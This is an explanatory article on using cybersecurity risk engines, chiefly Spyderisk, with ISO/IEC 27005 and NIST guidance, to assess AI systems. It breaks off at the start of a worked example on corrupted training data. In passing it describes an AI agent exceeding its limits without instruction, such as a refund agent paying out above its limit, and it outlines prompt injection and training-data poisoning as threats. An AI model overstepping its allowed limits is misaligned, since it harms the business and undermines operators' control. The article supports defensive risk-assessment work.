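# Assessing AI systems with cybersecurity risk engines: methods, threat mappings and limits

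## What a cybersecurity risk engine does

A cybersecurity risk engine is a procedure, usually software, that turns a description of a computer system into a ranked list of risks with suggested safeguards. Security engineers developed the method for ordinary information technology such as office networks, payment systems and industrial plant, and several groups now apply it to AI. How well it works for AI depends on how the engine produces its list, which relies on a few terms that security standards defined long before chatbots became common.

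### The basic terms

A retailer might put a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers, and it can look up orders in the retailer's customer database.

An *asset* is anything of value to the retailer that needs protection, such as the customer records, the database, the chatbot and the network that joins them. Surridge, Senior and Guthrie (2025), in *Cybersecurity*, also count people's roles in the system as assets, rather than the people themselves. If nobody is on shift to take over when the chatbot fails, the role of support clerk is unavailable, even if all the clerks are well.

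A *threat* is a potential cause of an unwanted event. For example, a visitor might type a message that leads the chatbot to fetch a stranger's home address. Security engineers call this prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Threats also include mistakes and faults, such as an administrator accidentally deleting the wrong table or a disk failing.

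A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit. Here, the retailer gave the chatbot's account permission to read every record in the database, although the chatbot needs only the logged-in customer's records.

The *consequence* is the unwanted effect on an asset. Security practitioners classify consequences as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information, integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that authorised people can reach it when they need it. Disclosing the stranger's address is a loss of confidentiality. If the visitor had got the chatbot to overwrite the address, that would have been a loss of integrity. A flood of junk requests that stalls the database causes a loss of availability.

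*Impact* is the size of the harm, such as a fine, the cost of writing to customers, and the loss of customers. *Likelihood* is the chance of the event within a stated period. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) divides likelihood into the chance that someone or something sets the event off and the chance that the event then does harm. Suppose the retailer is nearly certain that somebody will try prompt injection within a year, and estimates that such attempts have a one in five chance of exposing a record. The overall likelihood is then about one in five a year. Risk combines this likelihood with the impact.

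A *control* is a measure that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. The retailer could restrict the chatbot's account to the logged-in customer's records, so that a successful injection could no longer retrieve another customer's address through that account. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the control in place. For example, a thief with a stolen password could still log in as the customer and ask the chatbot for all of that customer's records.

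### Identify, analyse, evaluate, treat

ISO/IEC 27005 is the international standard for working through these terms in order. Its fourth edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), gives guidance to organisations that want to meet the requirements of a related standard, ISO/IEC 27001. Before the assessment, the organisation decides which systems are in scope and how much risk it will tolerate. It then follows four steps.

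The retailer first identifies its risks. It writes risk scenarios, each a chain of events from a first cause to an unwanted consequence, and names an owner for every risk, who has the authority to manage it and is accountable for it. It then analyses each scenario by assessing its consequences and likelihood, and derives a level of risk from the two. The levels can be words such as "low" and "high", or numbers. The 2022 edition added a third, semi-quantitative technique, according to PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a summary by a body that trains and certifies people in the standard. To evaluate the risks, the retailer compares their levels with the tolerance it set at the start and puts them in order of priority.

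To treat the risk, the retailer can drop the order look-up, insure against a breach, accept the risk or add controls. It compares the controls it has chosen with the reference list in ISO/IEC 27001, records which ones it applies and why it leaves out the rest, and asks the risk owner to accept the residual risk. If the owner refuses, the retailer has to add more controls or limit what the chatbot does.

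The 2022 edition of the standard replaced "impact" with "consequence", as PECB notes, and the change can confuse readers. Engine builders tend to need both words, because their software has to store what happened to an asset separately from how much it matters to the business.

### Two ways to look for risks

ISO/IEC 27005 describes two approaches to risk identification. The event-based approach works from the top down, with an analyst asking who or what could cause harm, what they want, and what strategic scenario would follow. For example, a fraud ring that wants addresses to sell could use the retailer's chatbot as an easy way in. PECB recommends this approach for getting a broad view of threats and judging how severe a scenario would be. In the asset-based approach, the analyst makes an inventory of assets, such as the database, the chatbot, the account and the network link, then looks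 for the threats and vulnerabilities of each. This takes longer but gives a better basis for estimating likelihood and deciding which control belongs where.

How much the two methods differ is debatable. O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, a chapter from a handbook on information security risk, warns that the asset-based method can be needlessly detailed or unfeasible for some organisations. It also cites the British standard BS 7799-3, which treats the two methods as fundamentally identical because an event is a threat exploiting a vulnerability and its consequence is a compromised asset. That is right in theory, but in practice the starting point affects what an analyst overlooks. An analyst who begins with motivated attackers may never consider a chatbot that misreads an innocent question and cancels the wrong order, while one who begins with an inventory can list many weaknesses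 in a database server before asking who would want the data.

Under the asset-based approach, if an organisation can list every valid combination of assets, threats and vulnerabilities within its scope, then, according to the standard, "in theory, all the risks would be identified". Surridge and colleagues call this a bold claim because it depends on finding all those elements first. The claim is nearly true by definition, but compiling a complete list is difficult. Twenty assets, thirty threats and ten vulnerabilities already make 6,000 combinations. Most make no sense, such as a flood exploiting a weak password, and someone has to sort through them. The list also omits any threat that nobody has yet described, which is the more serious problem for a technology as new as AI agents.

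### The American guide and its four threat sources

NIST's guide, SP 800-30, covers much the same material but prescribes less. An analyst may start from threats, from assets and impacts, or from vulnerabilities, and NIST sets no requirements for formality or rigour. NIST is also warier than ISO/IEC of listing combinations of threats and vulnerabilities. It says that pairing them one to one can be problematic even for a single information system, because there are so many of both and one threat event may exploit several vulnerabilities at once. It suggests scenarios as a partial remedy, since some vulnerabilities become exploitable only after an attacker has exploited others.

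The NIST guide's most useful contribution for AI is its classification of threat sources. It divides them into four types and lists the characteristics an assessor should rate for each. ISO/IEC 27005 has a similar classification, in which risk sources are human, environmental or technical, and human sources may be intentional or not.

| Threat source | NIST's description, in brief | What the assessor rates | In the chatbot example |
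|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit dependence on cyber resources | Capability, intent, targeting | A fraud ring tries prompt injection |
| Accidental | Erroneous actions by individuals in their everyday work | Range of effects | An administrator grants the wrong permission |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software through ageing, resource depletion or other circumstances beyond expected operating parameters | Range of effects | The database server runs out of storage |
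| Environmental | Natural disasters and failures of critical infrastructure outside the organisation's control | Range of effects | A power cut takes the data centre offline |

The division matters because likelihood is estimated from different evidence in each case. For adversaries, assessors judge intent, capability and targeting. For other threats, the guide bases the estimate on historical records and other empirical data. The guide's sample rating scales are coarse, with "moderate" covering 21 to 79 on a range from 0 to 100. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement.

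### From checklist to engine

An analyst could follow NIST's risk model or ISO/IEC 27005 with a spreadsheet, but neither is an engine. NIST's model names the risk factors but specifies no algorithm for combining their values, and ISO/IEC 27005 leaves the analyst to work out which threats apply and how likely they are. Simpler aids such as STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of attack, do even less. In *Automated Knowledge-Based Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phillips, Taylor and colleagues (2024) observe that STRIDE reminds an analyst what to consider but cannot by itself assess a risk. They also argue that when users must identify every threat and estimate every risk themselves, the result is subjective, incomplete and so slow to produce that many organisations update it only once a year.

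An engine adds a machine-readable model of the system, a knowledge base and a calculation. The model is a diagram in which the chatbot, the database and the customer are typed objects and "reads from" is a typed link, so that software can search it. The knowledge base describes asset types, threats, consequences and controls. Experts write it once, for reuse across systems, and they can draw on public catalogues of attacks on AI such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists. The calculation uses the model and the knowledge base to work out levels of risk.

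In the retailer's case, the knowledge base might hold a pattern in which a process takes text from the public and reads a data store through an account with rights to every record. The software searches the model for that pattern, finds the chatbot, and adds the matching threat to the list. It then calculates the threat's likelihood from the analyst's entries on who can be trusted and which controls are in place, combines it with the impact of a leak, and ranks the resulting risk against the others. The analyst restricts the account in the model and runs the calculation again to find the residual risk. Two analysts who enter the same model get the same answer, which a spreadsheet of expert opinion can't guarantee. The ranked list is also useful outside the security team. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, explains how registers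 of such risks feed into the risk profile of a whole enterprise.

Phillips and colleagues, whose open-source engine Spyderisk works this way, call its assessments consistent and complete "within the limits of the model". Those limits matter because the software will miss any link the analyst forgets to draw, such as the one between the chatbot and the refund system, and any threat the experts never recorded. People still decide what goes into the knowledge base, how the system is diagrammed and how much impact each loss would have.

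### What changes with a learned model or an agent

Programmers write the rules in conventional software, so if an order page shows a customer someone else's address, an engineer can in principle find the faulty line and correct it. A learned model gets its behaviour from data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and none of those numbers is a rule about when to reveal an address. A weakness may therefore be a tendency, spread through the whole model, that appears with some wordings and not others. The training data also becomes an asset to protect, since anyone who tampers with it can change how the finished model behaves. Much of security engineering depends on the boundary between data and commands, which blurs when a customer's message and the retailer's instructions reach the model as the same kind of text.

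The retailer's chatbot becomes an AI agent when it can issue refunds, send emails and change orders in pursuit of a goal such as "resolve the complaint". An agent usually consists of a model plus software that gives it tools. The analyst can list the tools, but the agent picks the sequence of steps as it runs, and may pick a different sequence tomorrow for the same complaint. A diagram of the system's connections therefore no longer shows everything it might do. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance on adopting agents, issued jointly with the American NSA and security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers five kinds of risk, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Risk engines already deal with permissions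 and configuration, but much less with behaviour.

### AI as target, tool and source of failure

AI can enter a security assessment in three ways, each with a different term. When the AI system is the target, it is an asset. For example, somebody might attack a chatbot to get at the records.

AI makes attackers who use it more capable, and so raises the likelihood of threats even to systems that contain no AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example from February 2026. A low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, and reportedly used stolen credentials to get into several devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Old, well-known controls would have helped, but AI let a weak attacker attempt more than before. An engine that used last year's estimates of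 attacker capability would therefore rank the risk too low.

The third possibility is that the AI system is itself the source of the failure, with no attacker involved. Official schemes have been slowest to name this one. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, a project to extend the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI, concentrates on the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defence that uses AI. None of these areas covers an AI system that causes harm unprompted. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", US agencies' term for AI in general since autumn 2026. It does not imply a system cleverer than people.) The gap began to close in October 2026 with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which defines a "control incident" as, in essence, an agent's significant breach of its limits without instruction from its operator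 or an attacker. The agencies distinguish this from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, because the AI system is the source of a control incident.

A risk engine needs a source for each threat, but NIST's four types of source were not written with AI agents in mind. For example, a retailer's agent told to clear a backlog of complaints might start issuing refunds above its limit while every server runs normally. The agent is not an adversary like a fraud ring or hostile state, and the accidental type covers mistakes by individuals. The structural type is the closest match because it includes software, but its description refers to ageing, depleted resources and conditions outside expected operating parameters. ISO/IEC's broader "technical" source could include this case, but the label gives the analyst little help in estimating likelihood. An agent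 has no record of intent and targeting that the analyst could rate, as a criminal group would, and a newly released model has almost no history.

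## Describing an AI system so that software can find its threats

Spyderisk, the open-source engine from the University of Southampton, shows in detail how software turns a diagram of a system into a list of threats. It builds on fifteen years of research, according to the Spyderisk Open Project's *Project overview*. Phillips and colleagues recount that the researchers first modelled airports and air traffic control, then 5G networks and health data. They modelled machine learning later, so how well the engine can assess a chatbot depends on how much of it the engine's vocabulary can describe.

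### Assets, relations and trust

The analyst first draws the system as it should work, with no attacker. Every asset belongs to a class from the knowledge base, such as "Process" (running software), "Data", "Host" (a computer) or "Adult". Typed arrows, called relations, link the assets, such as "hosts" from a server to the retailer's chatbot, or "interacts with" from the support clerk to the chatbot. The types matter because a chatbot that only reads customer records can leak them, while one that also updates them can also corrupt them.

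Each class has its own trustworthiness attributes, which rate how far people can expect the asset to behave correctly in one respect. An "Adult" has six:

- *Astuteness* is the ability to avoid insecure behaviour and spot deception.
- *Benevolence* is freedom from unprovoked malicious motives.
- *Competence* is the ability to do the job correctly even with incorrect inputs.
- *Reliability* is the tendency to avoid unprovoked mistakes.
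- *Availability* is the likelihood that the person will be there to do the job.
- *Timeliness* is the likelihood that the person will have up-to-date information.

The attributes of data are the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus authenticity, timeliness and "health", meaning freedom from self-spreading malware. The knowledge base supplies a default level for every attribute, and the analyst overrides any that look wrong. When Phillips and colleagues modelled a German steel mill that attackers had damaged in 2014, they left the office staff's astuteness at the default "medium" and raised the systems administrator's to "high".

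Each attribute has a consequence that undermines it, usually named after the attribute, as in "loss of availability". The analyst assigns impact levels to consequences only for the assets that matter most to the business. The retailer would rate loss of confidentiality in the customer records as high impact but assign no impact level to the server, because the engine determines how a compromised server endangers the records.

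Controls are also attached to assets, and many work only in combination, so the engine groups them into control strategies. For example, a shopper's browser can confirm that it has reached the retailer's real website only if the server holds a certificate and the browser checks it. The published knowledge base generously gives most strategies the top effectiveness rating, which means they stop the threat completely. Regular patching gets a lower rating because attackers can use a flaw before the fix arrives. A strategy can also introduce threats. Password logins keep strangers out, but they also let attackers intercept passwords or try ones stolen from other sites, so the engine includes those two attacks only where the system uses passwords.

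The engine divides threats into primary threats and secondary threats. A primary threat is a deliberate or accidental event, such as an attacker guessing a password or a clerk deleting the wrong file, and low trustworthiness makes it more likely. A secondary threat is the unavoidable effect of an earlier consequence. If forged data reaches the steel mill's furnace controller, the operators lose control of the furnace, and no safeguard can prevent that step. The engine joins these small causes and effects into chains and recalculates until no likelihood rises.

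### How a pattern finds a threat

The software searches for matching patterns, which are small templates of assets and relations. Each pattern belongs to one type of threat, which can appear many times in a system.

One pattern in the steel mill model describes an attacker who exploits a software flaw on a host computer from elsewhere on the network. The pattern requires a host and a network path through which outsiders can reach that host. A person who looks after the host is optional in the pattern but required for the control strategy, because the strategy combines a patching policy on the host with training for whoever applies the patches.

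The table shows how an expert might write a pattern for the retailer's chatbot. The rules are Spyderisk's and the example is invented.

| Part of the pattern | Rule | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Root node | Matches exactly one asset | The chatbot, and the visitor who types messages to it |
| Mandatory node | Matches one or more assets | The databases that hold customer records |
| Optional node | Matches any number of assets, or none | Clerks who check the chatbot's answers |
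| Prohibited node | Must match nothing | A gateway that limits each query to the logged-in customer |
| Mandatory link | Must be present | "Reads", from the chatbot to a database |
| Prohibited link | Must be absent | "Manages", from the visitor to a database, since its manager may see every record anyway |

A pattern can also require two of its nodes to match different assets. If the retailer runs two such chatbots, the software reports two threats. If the analyst adds the gateway to the diagram, the software no longer reports the threat, even if the real gateway doesn't work.

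### What the software adds to the diagram

Analysts leave out some assets and relations because they forget them or find them too tedious to draw. Construction patterns use the same kind of template to add these before the search for threats begins. For example, if a person uses a program that runs on a computer, a simple pattern records that the person also uses the computer. A more complex pattern replaces a single icon for an industrial controller with the process and data inside it, so that the general threats to processes and data apply to the controller too.

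The patterns run in a fixed order because later ones use what earlier ones added. Some repeat until they find nothing new, which lets the software trace a route across several networks. Others identify which programs communicate with which services, and where copies of data exist in storage, in memory or in transit.

The published network knowledge base contains 205 asset classes and 179 types of relation. Users can place 64 of the asset classes and draw 43 of the relation types themselves, and the software infers the rest. The knowledge base also holds 423 construction patterns and 595 generic threats. For the steel mill, Phillips and colleagues drew 13 assets and 19 relations. In under a minute, the software added 104 assets and 667 relations, then found 871 threats.

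No analyst with a spreadsheet could match that, but the software can infer only what follows from the drawing. The researchers had to add a secure building that the incident report never mentioned, because the engine would otherwise have treated the furnace as if it were in a public place. The most likely attack the engine then found matched the published account of the incident. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the researchers based the model on a report of that attack. A harder test would use a system whose weak points the modellers did not already know.

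AI agents add a further difficulty because they can write their own tools. Software can use construction patterns to infer that an agent with access to a server can reach the databases behind it, but not to infer which tools the agent will write later.

### No vulnerabilities and no attackers

Spyderisk's core leaves out vulnerability, a concept most security analysts would expect. Most comparable schemes define a threat as the exploitation of a vulnerability, so their software can't deduce a threat until somebody has recorded the weakness behind it. Phillips and colleagues wanted Spyderisk to find threats from a system's structure alone. They represent many vulnerabilities as missing controls, so "insufficient security training" becomes the absence of the control "security training". They represent others, including software flaws, by lowering a trustworthiness attribute. When researchers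 discover a new flaw in a web server, for example, the analyst lowers the server's trustworthiness and the existing generic threats become more likely.

This suits machine learning fairly well. Nobody can list every wording that would make a chatbot reveal an address, so an engine that needed such a list would report nothing. Spyderisk can report the threat wherever the pattern fits and leave the analyst to judge how far to trust the model. But this loses detail, because the whole weakness is reduced to one level on a scale of five or six, each an order of magnitude from the next. A chatbot that leaks on two per cent of attempts would probably get the same rating as one that leaks on five per cent, even though that difference could determine whether the retailer can launch the product.

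Spyderisk also has no classes of threat actor. A threat in its knowledge base is a potential cause of trouble, regardless of whether anyone has the motive, skill or opportunity to bring it about. The analyst represents a disloyal employee by lowering the benevolence of a role, and outside attackers by lowering the trustworthiness of whatever they can reach. The internet's trustworthiness is "very low" by default. Software bugs and honest mistakes enter the model in the same way.

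The analyst can therefore lower a rating instead of having to fit an AI agent into one of NIST's four threat sources. But the model no longer records why the rating is low. Two retailers, one worried about a determined fraud ring and the other about thousands of bored teenagers, might enter the same level although they need different defences.

### Threat lists attached to asset types

Phillips and colleagues contrast their method with two commercial engines, IriusRisk and ThreatModeler, which link a library of threats directly to types of asset. When an analyst adds a database to the diagram, the software lists the threats to databases. If asset type alone determined the list, a chatbot that knows only a shop's opening hours would get the same threats as one that can read every customer's record, and a person would have to remove those that don't apply.

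But such lists are much easier to write. An expert can add "prompt injection" to the entry for language models in an afternoon. A matching pattern takes longer because the expert has to specify which connections make the attack possible and check that the pattern doesn't match harmless systems. The comparison also comes from the builders of a competing tool, and outsiders can't easily check it because both products are closed source. Phillips and colleagues do acknowledge that IriusRisk has a complex risk calculation and that both products connect to other systems.

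The types of relation available also limit how precisely patterns can identify threats. APSIA, a research tool for security and privacy assessment, has six types of relation between assets. With so few, an engine could hardly distinguish a chatbot that reads customer records from one trained on them. The risks differ because a chatbot trained on a record may still reveal it after the record is deleted from the database.

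### Adding machine learning

Spyderisk's core concepts are generic, so experts can extend the engine to a new field by adding entries to its knowledge base. Senior, Carmichael and colleagues did this for medical devices in *Knowledge Modelling for Automated Risk Assessment of Cybersecurity and Indirect Patient Harms*. They broke a course of treatment down into processes and data. A sensor takes readings, software turns them into results, a patient or clinician decides what to do, and someone acts on the decision. A cyberattack at any stage can lead to one of six harms to the patient, such as misdiagnosis or delayed treatment.

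Their workflow assumes that a person reviews the results before anyone acts on them, and it leaves out devices that pass results directly to a machine that administers treatment. An AI agent that acts on its own output breaks the same assumption, so an expert would have to change the workflow before using it for agents.

The extension to AI began with a five-month project at the IT Innovation Centre, the Southampton group behind Spyderisk. The centre's *F-TRAIDS* describes a plan to apply ISO/IEC 27005 to properties such as explainability, transparency and data quality. The group's published work since then is narrower. *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, a paper by Senior and Taylor for an October 2025 workshop, concentrates on accuracy and fairness.

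They treat a machine-learning model and the training algorithm that produces it as two kinds of process, and place seven kinds of data around them. The algorithm learns from training data and writes the model parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Hyperparameters are the settings for training, such as how long it runs. Developers use validation data to choose those settings and testing data to check how accurate the model is. Once in use, the model combines inputs with its parameters to produce predictions. An analyst can draw the training phase alone, the phase of use alone, or, for a model that keeps learning, both in a loop where a fault in one phase can reach the other.

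These classifications save the experts a lot of work. Because parameters count as data, every threat already in the knowledge base for data applies to them. One such threat is theft, since an intruder who copies the parameter file steals the model. The model counts as a process, so it inherits threats such as overload and malware infection.

Senior and Taylor add three trustworthiness attributes:

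- *Accuracy* belongs to data and means the correctness of an output compared with reality.
- *Fairness* also belongs to data. It means that the data represent people equally and equitably, and that somebody has managed problems such as harmful bias.
- *Fair processing* belongs to processes and concerns whether they turn inputs into outputs that are equitable and not unduly harmful.

Separate attributes for data and processes let the engine distinguish a bank that trains a lending model on biased records from one whose model treats applicants unfairly for some other reason. The first bank needs better records, while the second has to change its model or how it uses the model.

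A new relation, "usesToTrain", links training data to the training algorithm. The paper's example pattern matches that relation and specifies that the algorithm becomes unreliable if the data lose their integrity. Through further threats, the damage spreads to the parameters and then the model, which makes inaccurate predictions. Data can lose their integrity by accident as well as through an attack, so this part of the extension already covers some failures without an attacker. Senior and Taylor also model malicious users who alter a model's inputs to make its predictions less accurate or less fair.

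### Fitting the engine to ENISA and NIST

The extension draws mainly on two official frameworks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a framework for AI security in 2023 with three layers, covering general cybersecurity, AI and the sector that uses the AI. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), also from 2023, organises risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Senior and Taylor argue that Spyderisk is compatible with both frameworks.

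| Framework | Layer or function | Counterpart in Spyderisk, according to Senior and Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Cybersecurity foundations | The computers and networks that the analyst has to draw anyway |
| ENISA | AI-specific practices | The new assets, threats and controls in the knowledge base |
| ENISA | Sector-specific practices | Some extra threats, and impact levels that the analyst sets to suit the sector |
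| NIST AI RMF | Govern | Support for accountability, transparency and reporting |
| NIST AI RMF | Map | The system model and the risks that the engine finds in it |
| NIST AI RMF | Measure | Calculated likelihoods and risk levels, which the organisation can track over time |
| NIST AI RMF | Manage | Recommended controls |

The fit with ENISA's first layer is the most convincing, because an analyst has to draw the infrastructure to get a working model. The fit with Govern is loose, because a report from the engine can show managers that a risk is high but can't give anyone the authority to delay a launch.

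The match with Measure needs the most care because the engine never tests the model. It calculates the likelihood of inaccurate predictions from ratings that the analyst or the knowledge base supplies. If the analyst rates the integrity of the training data as high, the engine will report reassuring results even when the data are poor. An organisation still has to run the model on real cases, count its errors and use the results to set the ratings.

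The ENISA framework sorts threats by type of attack, while the NIST framework sorts harms by whether they affect people, organisations or wider ecosystems. Spyderisk can store both, with attacks as threats and harms as consequences. An expert can therefore record a harm before anyone knows which attack, if any, would cause it, but the engine can't estimate the harm's likelihood until someone adds a cause.

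The NIST framework is also changing. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). Senior and Taylor took their definition of fairness from the 2023 text. If NIST rewords it, the engine could keep fairness as an attribute, because ENISA's framework also lists it, but the engine's builders might need a new source for the definition. In July 2024 NIST added a profile of the risks of generative AI, which is more relevant to chatbots than the original text, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile on critical infrastructure. An engine based on frameworks like these needs regular maintenance.

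### Coverage and testing

The extension's main strength is that it inherits Spyderisk's existing classes for networks, buildings, job roles, jurisdictions and personal data, with threats that cross from one to another. If a hospital trains a diagnostic model on patient records and keeps a copy on a laptop, an engine that covered only AI threats might list poisoned data and manipulated inputs. Spyderisk can also cover theft of the laptop and the privacy of the patients in the records. This matters because many attacks on AI systems will come through ordinary weaknesses of this kind.

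The extension's coverage of AI itself is thin. ENISA's framework lists eleven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the extension adds only accuracy and fairness. The older knowledge base covers some of the others, such as privacy and security, but the extension adds no attribute for explainability or for robustness, the ability to keep working well when conditions change. Senior and Taylor call the work initial and plan to add more characteristics, as well as AI systems that don't use machine learning.

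The larger gap for current technology is in describing agents. A language model counts as a machine-learning model, so an analyst can include the retailer's chatbot in the diagram, but the new classes cover nothing beyond a model's predictions. They can't represent an agent's goal, memory or choice of tools, and accuracy is a poor measure of its actions. An agent might describe an order correctly and then refund ten times the price. The closest existing consequence is "loss of reliability", which covers any process that makes too many errors and doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an unauthorised payment. The analyst could instead model the agent as an insider with a benevolence rating, although that Spyderisk attribute is meant for people.

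Senior and Taylor report that they encoded their threats successfully and that the threats form chains as intended. They don't report a field test, so it is unclear how often the engine would correctly predict failures and how often it would miss them.

The most likely source of such evidence is THEMIS 5.0, the EU-funded project behind their paper. It aimed to test tools for trustworthy AI in hospitals, ports and newsrooms. The project began in October 2023 and was due to last 36 months, according to the IT Innovation Centre. CORDIS's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, the official account of the first eighteen months, reports working prototypes and says the real-world pilots were still to come. It also says the project added an "attacker profile" to its modelling of human risk, which suggests the partners found some use for the threat actors that Spyderisk's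 core leaves out.

In a later *ERCIM News* article, two of the partners, Ruston McAleer and Borotis, recommend Spyderisk for checking AI systems before they go into use and for validating those already in use. The team was then working on clearer written explanations of the risks Spyderisk finds. They report that port operators stressed robustness, which the published extension lacks, and that journalists complained that accuracy varied between languages. A single accuracy rating would not show this variation unless the analyst drew each language's output as a separate asset. The project has been developing separate tools to assess accuracy and fairness, and their results could replace some of the analyst's guesses in Spyderisk.

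The article gives no figures for how well Spyderisk's warnings matched what happened in the pilots. The evaluation may not have been designed to produce any, since the project's list of deliverables on CORDIS describes a framework for assessing user experience and adoption. A hospital could like the software and use it widely without learning whether it finds the right threats.

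## Calculating how one failure leads to another

Pattern matching gives Spyderisk a list of threats but not their likelihoods. Most threats depend on others, so the engine has to calculate their likelihoods together. For example, an intruder can alter the retailer's customer records only after getting onto the network that holds them, and the altered records then lead the chatbot to give wrong answers. The engine calculates with ordered levels such as "low" and "medium" instead of percentages.

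### The scale

In the published network knowledge base, likelihood and trustworthiness use the same scale in opposite directions, so the more trustworthy an analyst rates something, the lower its assigned likelihood of going wrong.

| Likelihood | Meaning | Matching trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Likely to happen in minutes | Very low |
| High | Likely to happen in hours or days | Low |
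| Medium | Likely about once a year | Medium |
| Low | May or may not happen before a typical system is retired | High |
| Very low | Seldom happens before a typical system is retired | Very high |
| Negligible | Analysts can ignore the possibility | Safe |

According to Phillips and colleagues, the calculation works only if each level differs from the next by an order of magnitude. The engine never adds likelihoods together. A consequence with three possible causes, each rated "low", is therefore also rated "low", which is reasonable only if the combined likelihood of the three is still well below "medium".

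### The algorithm in nine steps

1. Set every threat and consequence to the lowest likelihood.
2. Set every trustworthiness attribute to its default, generally "very high", or to the lower level that the analyst entered.
3. Raise the likelihood of each primary threat if the attributes it depends on are low. The threat's own fixed frequency, which reflects matters such as the difficulty of the attack, also counts. If a control strategy is fully in place, its effectiveness puts a ceiling on the result.
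4. Raise the likelihood of each secondary threat if the consequences that cause it have become more likely, with the same allowance for frequency and controls.
5. Give each consequence the likelihood of its most likely cause.
6. Lower the trustworthiness attribute that each consequence undermines.
7. Go back to step 3, and repeat until a whole pass changes nothing.
8. Look up the risk of each consequence in a table of likelihood against impact.
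9. Give each threat the highest risk that it causes, directly or through later threats.

Step 6 links single events into attacks, so nobody has to write down the full attack in advance. If an intruder takes over a support clerk's laptop, the laptop becomes less trustworthy, and on the next pass every threat that starts from an untrustworthy laptop becomes more likely.

The ceiling in step 3 is the strategy's effectiveness converted to the inverted scale. A strategy with "safe" effectiveness caps its threat at "negligible". Regular patching has "high" effectiveness, so it caps its threat at "low".

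The table in step 8 ranks rare, severe events above frequent, minor ones. Phillips and colleagues chose this partly because they suspect that organisations overestimate how well they would handle a rare event, though they describe their evidence as anecdotal. In their published results, a high-impact consequence is high risk at medium likelihood, medium risk at low likelihood, low risk at very low likelihood and very low risk at negligible likelihood.

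### Why the calculation has to stop

Systems contain loops. For example, an overloaded program slows down its server, and the slow server makes the program's backlog worse. An algorithm that doesn't account for loops could go round this one forever.

Spyderisk's calculation can't run forever, because likelihoods only rise during it, trustworthiness only falls, and both scales have a limited number of levels. In the steel mill model, which uses a six-level scale, the likelihoods of the 871 threats and 277 consequences can each rise at most five times, for a total of 5,740 rises. Every pass except the last must include at least one of these rises, and most include many.

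The argument also depends on nothing in the calculation switching off a control. Some threats exist only because a control is present. Password theft, for example, requires a password login. If the theft could disable that login, it would remove its own cause, and its likelihood would have to fall again. Surridge and colleagues avoid this by treating controls as fixed inputs. An expert has to write a separate threat to represent an attacker getting round a control.

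### The logic behind the steps

Surridge and colleagues express the method as a set of equations in which every event is either true or false. They call a consequence a "behaviour" of the asset. If any one of several threats is enough to cause behaviour *B*, then:

*B* = *T*₁ OR *T*₂ OR … OR *T*ₙ

A secondary threat *T* occurs only if all of its causes hold:

*T* = *B*₁ AND *B*₂ AND … AND *B*ₙ

For software that depends on data, the choice between OR and AND can depend on whether the data is unavailable or wrong. Suppose the retailer trains a model to flag fraudulent refund claims, and the model reads each customer's history from two databases. If either database is enough to work with, the model stops only when both are unavailable, so the expert writes one threat with two causes joined by AND. But if the model can't detect false records, an error in either database is enough to mislead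 it, so the expert writes two separate threats, and the OR equation combines them. Adding a database therefore makes an outage less likely to stop the model, but makes the model more likely to be misled by an error.

Primary threats need a further term, because an asset can be untrustworthy before anything in the model has happened to it. The internet is the obvious case. Each cause of a primary threat is therefore true if an earlier threat produced the behaviour or if an outside influence, *U*, had the same effect:

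*T* = (*B*₁ OR *U*₁) AND (*B*₂ OR *U*₂) AND …

This lets an attack begin at several points. Surridge and colleagues give the example of a server that staff reach over the internet through a router. A disloyal employee could start an attack from a work laptop, go through the internet to the router, and crash the server. A stranger on the internet can start partway along the same path, so the engine finds that shorter attack as well.

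For a threat to occur, every control strategy that would block it must also be missing or faulty, and a strategy is missing if any one of its controls is missing. An analyst who forgets to record a control therefore gets a risk that is too high, and will probably look into it. In a scheme that lists weaknesses instead, forgetting one removes the risk from the results, and nothing prompts the analyst to check.

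To work with levels instead of true and false, the engine replaces each OR in the equations with the highest of the input levels, so a consequence is as likely as its most likely cause. It replaces each AND with the lowest, so an attack is as likely as its least likely requirement. NOT reverses the scale, so with *N* levels numbered from 0, level *k* becomes *N* − 1 − *k*. Spyderisk uses a modified form of these equations because one icon in its diagrams can stand for a whole group of assets.

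### A worked example: corrupted training data

Senior and Taylor give an example of this calculation, tracing a chain from corrupted training data to inaccurate predictions. Validation, which here means checking the trained model before anyone uses it, can break the chain if it detects that the parameters are wrong.

The paper gives no likelihoods, so the levels below are invented for illustration. Suppose the retailer's clerks sometimes label honest refund claims as fraudulent in the training records. The analyst expects a damaging batch of these mistakes about once a year, which is a "medium" likelihood. The analyst rates the impact of inaccurate predictions as high because they would lead the retailer to refuse refunds to honest customers.

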